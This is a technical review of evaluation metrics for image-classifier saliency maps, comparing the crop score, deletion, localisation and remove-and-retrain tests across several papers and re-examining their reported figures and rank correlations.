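Agarwal and Nguyen drew the boxes for localisation and cropping by thresholding each saliency map at a fraction of its maximum. For each method, they tried fractions in steps of 0.05 up to 0.95 on 1,000 held-out images, then applied the one with the best average result to the 2,000 test images. They ran this search separately for localisation and cropping, so a method's cropping box may differ from its localisation box.

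Searching over thresholds removes the advantage that squaring a map's values brings at a fixed threshold. The squared map exceeds 0.25 exactly where the original exceeds 0.5, so the search would find much the same box for both. The choice of threshold matters a great deal. The supplement's plots of held-out crop scores have an axis that runs up to 4.8, although no method's final score on ImageNet exceeds 0.38.

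Each method uses one threshold for all 2,000 images. Raising it to exclude a stray bright pixel that stretches the box on a few images may cut off useful parts of the others.

For deletion, Agarwal and Nguyen used Petsiuk and colleagues' code. It sets pixels to zero in order of attribution, 1,792 at a time, and takes 28 steps to cover an image.

### The scores

Lower scores are better in every column. The baseline is a box around the whole image for localisation and a random map for the other tests.

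| Method | Localisation error, ImageNet (%) | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 | Crop score, ImageNet | Crop score, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.7 | 0.2083 | 0.2151 | 0.3294 | 1.1170 |
| SP | 41.9 | 0.1996 | 0.2560 | 0.3774 | 1.1311 |
| SP-G | 38.95 | 0.1769 | 0.1944 | 0.3122 | 1.1148 |
| LIME | 28.05 | 0.1355 | 0.1919 | 0.1191 | 0.9597 |
| LIME-G | 26.55 | 0.1171 | 0.1582 | 0.1159 | 0.9568 |
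| MP | 29.35 | 0.1654 | 0.2014 | 0.1182 | 1.0413 |
| MP2 | 24.4 | 0.1530 | 0.1980 | 0.0890 | 0.9331 |
| MP2-G | 24.03 | 0.1311 | 0.1871 | 0.0540 | 0.9156 |
| FIDO-CA | 27.9 | 0.1638 | 0.1987 | 0.1071 | 0.9263 |

The inpainting variant scores better than its counterpart in all fifteen comparisons (three pairs of methods in five columns). Inpainting therefore improves results under both cropping and deletion, although the best method differs between the two.

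The three metrics disagree on how much the inpainter helps. Localisation error falls by 5.32 points from MP to MP2-G, but only 0.37 of those points come from the inpainter, and the rest come from changing MP to MP2. On ImageNet, the inpainter accounts for about 64 per cent of the improvement in deletion and 55 per cent of the improvement in the crop score. Judged by localisation alone, the inpainter would seem to hardly matter for this method.

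SP does worse than a random map on both datasets when scored by cropping. Agarwal and Nguyen trace its poor localisation to the grey patch, which lowers the class probability even when the patch is far from the object. With a larger patch of 53 by 53 pixels, the average change in probability outside the object's box was 0.09 for SP and 0.04 for SP-G, across 1,000 images. SP's maps therefore tend to show a large blob around the object. A box drawn around the blob includes a lot of background, which would also hurt the crop score.

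A random saliency map has pixels above almost any threshold in all parts of the image, so its crop box is probably close to the whole image and its score close to the average −log(p) for uncropped images. If so, the classifier's typical probability (the geometric mean) is about 0.72 on ImageNet and 0.33 on Places365. Every method scores higher on Places365 mainly because the scene classifier is less confident even on uncropped images.

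The best crop score, MP2-G's 0.054, is still positive. Averaged on the logarithmic scale, the class probability on its crops was about 5 per cent lower than the crops' share of the image area, with the 0.05 floor applied. A fixed box covering the central half of the image might have done better. Its area alone would lower its score by 0.69, so it would beat MP2-G unless the typical class probability fell from 0.72 to below 0.47. In the 2017 results, GoogLeNet's average −log(p) did not get worse when it was given only the centre box. The comparison is not exact, because the 2020 test used only images that the classifier had recognised whole, and cropping such images is more likely to do harm. But Agarwal and Nguyen report no centre-box score, so it is unclear whether any of the eight methods' crops beat a box that ignores the map.

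### Where the text and the tables differ

Agarwal and Nguyen write that MP2-G beat all the other methods on deletion. In their table, however, LIME-G scores better on both datasets, with 0.1171 against 0.1311 on ImageNet and 0.1582 against 0.1871 on Places365. They may have meant only MP, MP2 and FIDO-CA, the methods they name in the corresponding claim about the crop score, and the claim is true for those three. If MP2-G had come first on ImageNet and LIME-G second, the correlation between cropping and deletion would be 0.74 instead of 0.67.

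The localisation error of the whole-image box, which ignores the saliency map, is given as 38.56 per cent in one place and 39.7 per cent in another. SP-G's error is 38.95 per cent, slightly worse than the first figure and slightly better than the second. The 39.7 figure fits the rest of the table better. Each of the 2,000 images is either a success or a failure, so every error must be a multiple of 0.05 points, which 38.56 is not.

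MP2-G's 24.03%, the best result in the column, also doesn't correspond to a whole number of images out of 2,000. It may come from a slightly different number of images or be a misprint. Either way, MP2-G leads MP2 by seven or eight images in 2,000. If the two methods had different outcomes on 60 images, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about eight.

In the 2019 version, Agarwal and colleagues give the average area of the human-drawn boxes as 20.28 per cent of the image, which is harder to reconcile with these figures. A whole-image error of about 40 per cent means that the human-drawn box fills more than half the image in about 60 per cent of cases, so the average area would have to be above 30 per cent. The two figures must come from different images or measurements, which makes it hard to judge how much room the test images left for cropping.

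### How far the rankings agree

With eight methods, Spearman's rho is 1 − Σd²/84. On ImageNet, cropping and deletion give these ranks:

| Method | Rank by crop score | Rank by deletion | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP2-G | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| MP2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| FIDO-CA | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| LIME-G | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| MP | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| LIME | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| SP-G | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| SP | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 28, so rho is 0.67. Kendall's tau is 0.57, with 22 pairs of methods in the same order and 6 reversed. The next table gives rho for the other comparisons too, first with all eight methods and then with one family left out.

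| Rankings compared | All eight | Without SP and SP-G | Without LIME and LIME-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and localisation, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Deletion and localisation, ImageNet | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Cropping and deletion, ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Cropping and deletion, Places365 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Cropping on ImageNet and on Places365 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
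| Deletion on ImageNet and on Places365 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Cropping agrees with localisation much better than with deletion, as expected, since cropping and localisation both score a box. The agreement is still informative because localisation compares the box with a human-drawn one, while cropping runs the classifier on the cropped image. On these images, most of which should show a single object, a method whose boxes fit the object well usually gives good crops too.

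Changing the dataset reorders the methods on deletion (0.86) about as much as replacing deletion with localisation does (0.83). Cropping gives nearly the same order on both datasets, but on each of them, replacing deletion with cropping reorders the methods more than changing the dataset does under either test.

The last two columns show where the disagreement comes from. SP and SP-G come last on both cropping and deletion on ImageNet, which accounts for most of the correlation between the two tests. Without them, rho drops to 0.20. If LIME and LIME-G are left out instead, cropping, deletion and localisation all rank the remaining six methods in the same order: MP2-G, MP2, FIDO-CA, MP, SP-G, SP.

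On ImageNet, FIDO-CA sits between MP2 and MP on both cropping and deletion. This is a little surprising because FIDO-CA searches for a sufficient region, which cropping rewards, so it ought to do better against the MP methods on cropping than on deletion. On Places365 it does move ahead of MP2 on cropping, but the two methods are 0.0068 apart on cropping and 0.0007 apart on deletion.

The lower correlation on Places365 depends on similarly small differences. SP-G ranks fourth on deletion there and seventh on cropping. Its deletion score of 0.1944 is only 0.007 better than MP's 0.2014. If SP-G had scored slightly worse than MP, the deletion order would have been the same as on ImageNet, and the correlation with cropping would have been 0.71 instead of 0.48.

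### What eight related methods can show

Two unrelated tests would reverse six or fewer of the 28 pairs about 3 per cent of the time, and nine or fewer (nine were reversed on Places365) about 14 per cent of the time. These calculations wrongly treat the eight methods as independent. Three are inpainting versions of others on the list, MP2 is a revision of MP, and variants of one method tend to score alike.

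The eight methods are more realistically treated as three families: the sliding patches, the LIME methods, and the four methods that search for a mask. By average score, the mask methods rank first in the cropping test on both datasets, LIME second and the sliding patches last. In the deletion test, LIME ranks first, the mask methods second and the sliding patches last. Both tests rank the sliding patches last, but two unrelated tests would agree on the worst of three families one time in three.

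Several of the differences behind the ranks are also too small to trust. On ImageNet, FIDO-CA, LIME-G, MP and LIME take third to sixth place on cropping with scores between 0.1071 and 0.1191, a range of 0.012. If the difference between two methods' crop scores had a standard deviation of only 0.5 across images, the standard error of the average over 2,000 images would be 0.011. Agarwal and Nguyen give no standard errors for any of the three tests. If the four methods are treated as tied, three of the six reversals remain. MP2-G and MP2 both beat LIME-G on cropping but lose to it on deletion, and MP2 does the same against LIME. The largest of these gaps on cropping, between MP2-G and LIME-G, is 0.062.

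In the 2019 version, Agarwal and colleagues ran both deletion and insertion on six methods and found no significant difference between the inpainting variants and their counterparts on either test. They also doubted the deletion test itself, because it assumes that pixels contribute independently and because an unrealistic image may itself lower the probability. The published version reports consistent improvements on deletion and replaces insertion with the crop score. It also adds MP2 and MP2-G, but the LIME and SP pairs are in both versions, so the earlier finding weakens the evidence from deletion that inpainting helped LIME and SP.

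The published experiment includes no insertion scores, so it cannot show whether insertion agrees with cropping more closely than deletion does. It also omits gradient methods, Grad-CAM and RISE. All eight methods hide parts of the image and measure the class probability, so the results do not show how cropping and deletion would rank methods that use the network's internals.

### The two LIME methods

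LIME-G's deletion score is 14 per cent lower than LIME's on ImageNet and 18 per cent lower on Places365. Their cropping scores are nearly equal, differing by 0.0032 and 0.0029 respectively. Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that the cropping scores are close because both methods score whole superpixels, and the most salient pixels may fall in the same superpixels whichever fill is used.

This could produce a tie on cropping and a gap on deletion. Suppose LIME ranks five superpixels A, B, C, D, E, LIME-G ranks them B, A, C, E, D, and the threshold keeps the top three. Both methods then mark A, B and C, so their boxes, crops and crop scores are identical. Deletion removes A first for LIME and B first for LIME-G, and later removes D and E in different orders. If B matters more to the classifier than A, or E more than D, LIME-G gets the lower deletion score.

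Agarwal and Nguyen offer this only as a hypothesis for the crop scores, and one of their results is weak evidence against it. If the two methods usually marked the same superpixels, their localisation errors should also be nearly equal, but LIME-G's error is 1.5 points lower, or 30 images in 2,000. Localisation uses its own threshold, so the boxes could match at one threshold and differ at the other. The paper does not report how often they match.

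Differences in stability may also contribute to the gap on deletion. LIME chooses its sets of superpixels at random, so its map of an image changes from run to run. Agarwal and Nguyen ran each method with five random seeds on 1,000 ImageNet images, using 50 superpixels. The rank correlation between maps of the same image averaged 0.57 for LIME and 0.67 for LIME-G. On Places365, the figures were 0.59 and 0.72. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute LIME's instability to its grey-filled images. A less stable order has more superpixels misplaced by chance. These errors worsen the deletion score wherever they occur in the order, but affect the cropping score only if they move a superpixel across the threshold. The differences in stability and deletion score are both larger on Places365, though two datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

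Superpixels might also explain why LIME compares so much better with the mask methods on deletion than on cropping. A superpixel covers about 1,000 pixels on average, and LIME can give high values to several that lie far apart. A crop has to enclose them all, so scattered superpixels would enlarge LIME's crop without affecting its deletion score. Measuring the size of each method's crops would test this, but the published tables contain only a single score that combines area and probability.

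## Later uses of the crop score, 2018 to 2026

Few other papers that use the crop score also ran a masking test on the same maps. Chang and colleagues did so for the variants of their method FIDO, and the two tests broadly agree. Phang and colleagues' masking test favoured one of two models, while the crop scores of earlier versions favour the other. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) uses an adapted version of the score without the crop. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) includes no masking test. These papers also use different rules for turning a map into a box, and changing the rule alone can shift a score by more than the difference between methods.

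### FIDO and pixel removal

FIDO gives each pixel a probability of staying in the image. It samples on-off masks from these probabilities, fills the dropped pixels, and adjusts the probabilities until a small set of kept pixels preserves the class score. Its variants differ in how they fill the dropped pixels. FIDO-Mean uses the average colour of the training images, FIDO-Blur a blurred copy of the image, FIDO-Random random colours, and FIDO-Local the average of nearby kept pixels. FIDO-VAE and FIDO-CA use generative models.

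Chang and colleagues computed crop scores with a ResNet classifier on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Deconvnet is a relative of the gradient method.

| Source of the box | Localisation error (%) | Crop score |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO-CA | 57.0 | −0.021 |
| 2017 masking model | 47.8 | 0.076 |
| Human-drawn boxes | 0.0 | 0.392 |
| Centre box | 46.9 | 0.414 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9 | 0.433 |
| FIDO-VAE | 50.2 | 0.433 |
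| FIDO-Local | 46.7 | 0.543 |
| Gradient | 52.1 | 0.577 |
| Deconvnet | 49.4 | 0.627 |
| FIDO-Random | 50.8 | 0.728 |
| FIDO-Blur | 51.6 | 0.766 |
| FIDO-Mean | 53.1 | 0.836 |
| Whole image | 59.7 | 1.029 |

Only two of the ten attribution methods, FIDO-CA and the 2017 masking model, beat the centre box. Both have objectives close to the crop score.

FIDO-CA has the best crop score and the worst localisation error of the ten. Spearman's rho between the two columns is 0.26 for the attribution methods, or 0.74 without FIDO-CA, compared with 0.95 in Agarwal and Nguyen's experiment. Chang and colleagues expected FIDO-CA to localise poorly because it marks few pixels, while human-drawn boxes are typically large. Their threshold of 0.5 for both tests probably contributed too. With it, FIDO-CA's localisation error was only 2.7 points lower than the whole-image box's. When Agarwal and Nguyen tuned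 a threshold for localisation, the gap was about 12 points, though on different images.

For the masking test, Chang and colleagues replaced pixels in 1,533 correctly classified images, in order of attribution, with content from CA-GAN, the generative model that FIDO-CA uses. They counted the pixels needed to produce a given share of the total drop in the class's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). FIDO-CA needed the fewest, followed by FIDO-VAE and FIDO-Local, and then the variants with blurred or random fills. The crop scores put these three groups in the same order.

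This agreement matters because, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, FIDO-CA has an obvious advantage in a removal test that fills the removed regions with its own generative model. Cropping involves no fill, and FIDO-CA still leads FIDO-VAE by 0.45 on the crop score.

FIDO also ranks above Meaningful Perturbation in both tests. On a subset of 1,000 images, Meaningful Perturbation's crop score was 1.097 with a blurred fill and 0.912 with random colours, while FIDO scored 0.763 and 0.784 with the same fills. The comparison may be unfair to Meaningful Perturbation. The removal test used the same penalty on mask size for both methods, although Chang and colleagues note that Meaningful Perturbation needs roughly five times the penalty to produce visually comparable maps. If the crop scores came from the same maps, Meaningful Perturbation's boxes would have been larger and its scores worse as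 a result.

The removal test did not include the 2017 masking model, so FIDO-CA's win over it rests on a crop-score difference of 0.097. Chang and colleagues also measured a localisation error of 47.8 per cent for the publicly released masking model, whereas Dabkowski and Gal had reported 36.7 per cent for the version they trained on ResNet-50. Chang and colleagues do not explain the gap, which leaves some doubt about whether the model performed as well as it could.

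### Masks for one classifier and masks for any classifier

Phang and colleagues trained masking networks in two settings. In the fixed setting, the network learns to mask images for one unchanging classifier. In the classifier-agnostic setting, which they took from Żołna and colleagues, the classifier continues to train on masked images, and the masking network trains against a pool of the classifier's past versions. Maps from the fixed setting should show what one classifier uses, while maps from the classifier-agnostic setting should show what any classifier could use.

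Phang and colleagues scored these models on 50,000 images they set aside from ImageNet's training set. The rows below are for models trained both to keep the marked region recognisable and to make the classifier uncertain about the rest. DFNet is an inpainting network that fills the masked area during training.

| Source of the box | Localisation error (%) | Crop score | Average mask value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
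| Fixed, no fill | 35.7 | 0.07 | 35.5 |
| Agnostic, no fill | 33.4 | 0.13 | 47.1 |
| Fixed, DFNet | 39.6 | −0.03 | 32.7 |
| Agnostic, DFNet | 38.7 | 0.01 | 32.3 |
| Centre box | 68.1 | −0.09 | 49.8 |
| Whole image | 50.9 | 0.44 | 100.0 |

The centre box has a better crop score than any of the trained models, the best of which scores −0.03, but a worse localisation error than the whole image.

Cropping and localisation rank the trained models in nearly opposite orders, with a rho of −0.72 across the ten models with complete results (four trained without a fill and six with one). The models with DFNet mark about a third of the image, which helps their crop scores, while masks covering nearly half of it fit the human-drawn boxes better. The correlation would be higher if it included models that saw only the classifier's earliest layers, because those did badly on both tests. Even so, among reasonably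 good methods, good localisation clearly doesn't guarantee a good crop score.

For the masking test, remove-and-retrain, Phang and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from the training images, trained new classifiers on what remained, and measured how far accuracy fell. Of the final fixed and agnostic models, the agnostic model removed the useful information more effectively. In the table, the fixed setting has the better crop scores, with or without DFNet. Those crop scores are for earlier versions of the models, so the two tests did not score exactly the same maps.

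An example from Żołna and colleagues suggests why the tests would disagree. Suppose every picture consists of two identical copies side by side, and a classifier uses only the left one. A map for that classifier marks the left half, while a classifier-agnostic map marks both. At equal class probability, the left-half map has a crop score 0.69 lower (better), because its box is half the size. Remove-and-retrain ranks the agnostic map higher, because a new classifier can still learn from the right half when only the left is deleted. If the goal is to show what the original classifier used, only the crop score ranks the two maps correctly.

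### Scoring a mask without cropping

Stalder and colleagues trained a network, the Explainer, to produce a mask for every class in one pass. They compared it with other methods using a score adapted from Dabkowski and Gal's:

s = log(max(A, 0.05)) − log(Σ p(c)), with the sum running over the classes present in the image.

A is the average value of the mask, and p is the classifier's output on the masked image. The formula resembles the crop score, but the paper describes no crop, so this is a masking test with a penalty for area. A stray pixel barely changes the score, because it adds almost nothing to A and there is no crop box for it to enlarge.

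The change removes an important safeguard against empty masks, which hide the whole image. With the classifier VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC, an empty mask scores −0.85, where lower is better. RISE scores −0.82, and Extremal Perturbations, a successor to Meaningful Perturbation, scores −0.77. The area term contributes −3.00 to the empty mask's score. The classifier's outputs for the right classes on an empty image still typically sum to about 0.12, which adds only 2.15. In Phang and colleagues' crop test with 1,000 classes, an empty mask scored 4.72.

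A mask that dims every pixel by half also does well, although it marks no pixel as more important than any other. It scores −0.53, against 0.15 for the whole image. Nearly all of this improvement comes from halving the mask's average value, which lowers the score by 0.69.

Stalder and colleagues ran a second masking test on four of the methods. They masked images of one class with the mask for that class, then with masks for other classes, and recorded the class probability averaged over nine thresholds. A good mask for "dog" should keep the dog recognisable, and a mask for "cat" should hide it. On unmasked images of dogs, the average probability was 58.0 per cent.

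| Method | Adapted score | "Dog" with dog mask (%) | "Dog" with cat mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −1.41 | 41.9 | 8.2 |
| Explainer | −1.32 | 57.6 | 5.9 |
| RISE | −0.82 | 45.1 | 23.7 |
| Network with the 2017 training objective | −0.31 | 61.2 | 57.6 |

The last row is a version of Dabkowski and Gal's masking model that uses their 2017 objective but Stalder and colleagues' network. It retains the most probability with the right mask, and nearly as much with the wrong one, because its masks cover too much of the image. Ranked by the gap between the last two columns, the Explainer comes first, followed by Grad-CAM, RISE and the 2017 objective. The adapted score gives the same order, but with Grad-CAM above the Explainer. Stalder and colleagues point out that their score favours very small masks, which disadvantages a method designed to include less important evidence. Mokuwe and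 colleagues made a similar objection to the original crop score.

*XRAI* (2019) proposes another test of sufficiency, which does not use a crop. It starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels that a map ranks highest, and plots accuracy or class probability against the amount of information in the image, measured by entropy. The curve covers many region sizes, whereas a single crop covers only one. In the paper's example, a husky is enough for the classification, but a user would still want to know that the snow behind it matters too, which a crop of the husky cannot show.

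### LIME with modern inpainting

Lindl and colleagues replaced the inpainting model in LIME-G, the version of LIME that inpaints hidden superpixels, with a newer one called LaMa. Their method, LILI, also widens each hidden area by a few pixels, because the edges of superpixels often leave slivers of an object visible and LaMa can reconstruct the object from them. In one of their examples, LaMa restored three hidden rose hips until the researchers widened the mask.

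They tested 100 random ImageNet images with the classifier InceptionV3. For each map, they tried 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95 per cent of the highest superpixel weight, and kept the lowest crop score for that image. The table gives the averages.

| Widening (pixels) | LILI | LIME-G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.766 | −1.637 |
| 3 | −1.816 | −1.699 |
| 5 | −1.733 | −1.647 |
| 8 | −1.692 | −1.744 |

LIME, which replaces each hidden superpixel with its average colour, scores −1.625. Without widening, LIME-G is only 0.012 better. Agarwal and Nguyen also found the two nearly tied.

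At its best setting, LILI leads LIME by 0.191 and LIME-G by 0.072. Lindl and colleagues conclude that LILI gives better explanations, but they report no significance test for the crop score. The interquartile ranges, which span the middle half of the images' scores, are 1.07 to 1.37 wide. For a bell-shaped distribution, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 to 1.0 and a standard error of about 0.08 to 0.10 for each average. If the methods' scores were unrelated across images, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.12, and neither of LILI's leads would be convincing.

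The methods were tested on the same images, however, and some images are easy for all of them. If the scores correlate at 0.7, the standard error of a difference falls to about 0.06. LILI's lead over LIME would then be about three standard errors, and its lead over LIME-G little more than one. A paired test on the 100 images would show which case applies. It would also need to allow for the choice of widening, because each method's best setting was chosen from four using the same images that produced its final score, and LIME-G beats LILI when the widening is 8 pixels.

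Chang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of images can affect scores and rankings. FIDO-CA scored −0.021 on all 50,000 images and −0.092 on the subset of 1,000, and FIDO-Blur and FIDO-Random swapped ranks between the two sets.

Lindl and colleagues also measured stability by running each method ten times on every image. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (complete agreement), averaged 0.889 for LIME, 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G. LIME, the most stable of the three, has the worst crop score. Agarwal and Nguyen had found LIME-G more stable than LIME, but they used a different fill for LIME and a different measure, so inpainting doesn't have a consistent effect on stability across the two papers. Stability is a poor measure of faithfulness, because a method that produced the same wrong map every time would score 1.

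### Three ways to set the threshold

The simplest approach is to fix the rule for choosing the threshold in advance. Chang and colleagues used 0.5 for FIDO, while Phang and colleagues used each map's average value and drew the box around the largest connected region. A fixed rule works well for trained masks because most of their values are close to 0 or 1, so any threshold in between marks nearly the same region. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps have many intermediate values, so their boxes depend much more on the threshold.

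A second rule is to choose one threshold per method using held-out images. Agarwal and Nguyen did this separately for cropping and localisation. Chang and colleagues tuned the thresholds of Grad-CAM, Deconvnet and the gradient method only for localisation, then cropped with the same boxes. This may have worsened those methods' crop scores.

Lindl and colleagues' rule picks the best threshold separately for each image. In this made-up example, three images have these crop scores at three thresholds:

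| Image | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Average | −0.47 | −0.63 | −0.07 | −1.17 |

The best single threshold gives −0.63, and choosing for each image gives −1.17. In general, if sᵢ(t) is the score of image i at threshold t, then

(1/n) Σᵢ minₜ sᵢ(t) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(t*)

for any single threshold t* among those tried. Each image's lowest score is at most its score at t*, so the same holds for the averages. The search can only lower the result or leave it unchanged.

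Choosing the best threshold for each image can also change the ranking. Suppose method A scores −1.0 on every image at every threshold, where lower is better. Method B scores −1.5 at one threshold and +1.0 at the other 19, and the good threshold varies unpredictably from image to image. With any single threshold for all images, A wins easily. With the best threshold for each image, B wins by 0.5. The rule favors methods whose scores vary with the threshold, provided they are occasionally very good.

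There is still a case for the search because it requires no human label, so a user explaining the classifier's predicted class could run it too. It also prevents a stray bright pixel from stretching the box, as long as the pixel is weaker than the region that matters. But keeping the best of 20 attempts would improve the score of almost any set of boxes. A fair baseline would use centred boxes of 20 sizes and keep the best size for each image. Lindl and colleagues report no such baseline.

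### Why scores from different papers do not compare

Dabkowski and Gal's best method scored 0.318 in 2017, and LILI scored −1.816 in 2026. The table shows the many other differences between the experiments.

| Experiment | Classifier | Threshold | Whole-image score | Best attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabkowski and Gal | GoogLeNet | Fixed for the masking model | 1.366 | 0.318 |
| Chang and colleagues | ResNet | Fixed for FIDO, tuned for three others | 1.029 | −0.021 |
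| Agarwal and Nguyen | ResNet-50 | Tuned on held-out images | Not reported | 0.054 |
| Phang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Each map's average | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| Lindl and colleagues | InceptionV3 | Best of 20 per image | Not reported | −1.816 |

The whole-image scores, which involve no attribution map, range from 0.44 to 1.366. The change from GoogLeNet to ResNet alone accounts for 0.337, more than twice the difference between the masking model and the gradient method in 2017. Phang and colleagues' figure is lower still, probably because the classifier had seen those images during training.

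Dabkowski and Gal calculated the score for the labelled class, even on images that GoogLeNet misclassified, whereas Lindl and colleagues used the class that InceptionV3 predicted. If a classifier gives a photograph of a husky a probability of 0.02 for "husky" and 0.80 for "malamute", the −log(p) term is 3.91 for the label and 0.22 for the prediction.

The combined effect is visible in LIME's scores, which were 0.119 in Agarwal and Nguyen's ImageNet experiment and −1.625 in Lindl and colleagues'. The difference of 1.74, for essentially the same method, is about nine times LILI's lead over LIME. The threshold rule probably accounts for much of the difference, but its exact share is unknown because neither paper reports crop area and class probability separately.

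*Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations* (2021) uses crop scores to compare differently trained classifiers on bird photographs, using gradient maps for all of them. Here too, the score depends on the classifier, which can get a better score because its maps are more concentrated or simply because it assigns higher probabilities to the correct species.

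Subtracting a baseline's score corrects for some of this. The 2017 masking model scored 0.318 with GoogLeNet and 0.076 with ResNet, but its lead over the centre box was similar, at 0.327 and 0.338. Subtraction cannot correct for how a method's own boxes were drawn, because a baseline box has no threshold. The gradient method beat the centre box by 0.194 in 2017 but lost to it by 0.163 in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Its tuned threshold in that experiment was 1.2 times the map's average, whereas Fong and Vedaldi had chosen 5 times the average.

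## How the choice of fill changes masking-based rankings

The crop score depends on the rule for drawing the box. Masking tests instead require a fill and an order of removal, and both choices can change which attribution methods rank highest. Nieradzik and colleagues scored 14 methods on 15 combinations of classifier and image collection. When methods are ranked by average score, those that do well on deletion tend to do poorly on insertion (Spearman's rho = −0.42), although both tests used a black fill. The gradient method is third on deletion and last on insertion. Changing the fill matters less here, since inserting into a black image and into a blurred copy gives similar rankings (rho = 0.80).

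Whether cropping-based rankings agree with masking-based ones therefore depends on which masking test is used. Researchers have traced the disagreement to two side effects of masking and tried several repairs, but different methods rank first depending on the repair.

### Unfamiliar images and visible outlines

A masked image is out-of-distribution, or unlike the images the classifier was trained on. The class probability may fall because the evidence is gone or because the image looks strange, and a deletion curve combines both effects. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, greying out part of a freight car lowers its class probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out irregular pieces of the background lowers it to 0.003, although the car is still there.

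Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 of the partly greyed images that LIME generates, 500 for each of 200 photographs. The classifier's top prediction was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom) for about 20.5 per cent of them, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if predictions were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes. When the pieces were inpainted instead of greyed, the predictions were spread almost evenly. LIME fits its linear model to the class probabilities of these images, so if the probability is near zero whichever pieces are hidden, the fit has little variation from which to estimate each piece's importance.

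*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared deletion, which it calls pixel flipping, with a control that removes random pixels instead of highly ranked ones. It attributes the drop in the model's output partly to the loss of information in the removed pixels and partly to their isolation, since scattered holes give an image a texture that photographs don't have. Two maps that find equally important pixels can therefore get different deletion scores if one is more scattered.

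The other side effect comes from the outline of the masked area, because a grey patch in the shape of a bird still shows a bird's silhouette. Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 photographs of birds, used a segmentation network to find each bird's outline, and filled the area inside it in four ways. They then ran the classifier Inception-v3 on the images and measured each image's structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

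| Fill for the bird | Still classified correctly (%) | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 26.4 | 0.941 |
| Grey | 13.3 | 0.731 |
| Inpainted background | 8.9 | 0.707 |
| Noise | 4.4 | 0.692 |

They conclude that inpainting removes the evidence for the bird more effectively than blur or grey does. This is hard to infer from accuracy alone, because noise (last row) lowers accuracy further than inpainting does while producing a much less realistic image. Grey and noise erase exactly the same pixels and leave the same outline, so the 8.9-point gap between them must come from how the classifier responds to the fill.

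Blurring also leaves some evidence for the class in the image. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the entire area of each of their 2,000 ImageNet test images, the class probability still averaged 0.32. With that fill, the average deletion curve therefore ends well above zero, however good the saliency map is.

Filling hidden regions with their average colour can also hide too little. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden superpixels and found that filling each with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than filling them all with one colour. The effect grew with the number of superpixels, because smaller superpixels are more uniform, so their average is closer to the original. Lindl and colleagues' LIME baseline, which used average colours, therefore probably hid less than Agarwal and Nguyen's grey one.

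### Retraining after removal

One repair is to train the classifier on masked images, so that the masked test images resemble its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR), the masking test that Phang and colleagues later used. Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels of every training and test image and replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with an average colour. They then trained five new ResNet-50 classifiers from scratch for each method and level. Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should make the new classifiers much less accurate.

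On intact ImageNet images, the classifier's accuracy is 76.68 per cent. It falls to 0.5 per cent when a random 90 per cent of the pixels are replaced, but a classifier trained on such images reaches 63.53 per cent. Most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy therefore has little to do with a shortage of usable information. But some of the recovery may come from evidence that the original classifier never used, so the two figures do not cleanly separate the effect of unfamiliar images from the effect of lost evidence.

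Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial problem with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed features in the worst possible order, uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while they were removing only uninformative features. With retraining, it held steady until they had removed 75 per cent of the features and began removing the informative ones. An ordinary deletion test, which doesn't retrain the model, would have given a high score to a completely wrong ranking.

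On real photographs, three well-known methods ranked lower under ROAR: the gradient method, Guided Backprop (a variant that blocks negative signals on the way back through the network) and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one). All three seemed to find important pixels when tested without retraining, but with retraining they did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. They also did no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier.

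SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, did no better than random either. The best methods were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance across the noisy copies. Squaring without averaging raised the three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring changes the order of pixels only when some values are negative, so the basic methods must have failed partly because they ranked strongly negative pixels last.

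Grad-CAM also does well under ROAR, at least on the small images of CIFAR-10. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods on that dataset and found that Grad-CAM was among the best and Integrated Gradients was much worse. Testing each method at five levels of removal, with three repeats, took 120 rounds of training, and the paper gives this amount of training as the reason for not using ImageNet.

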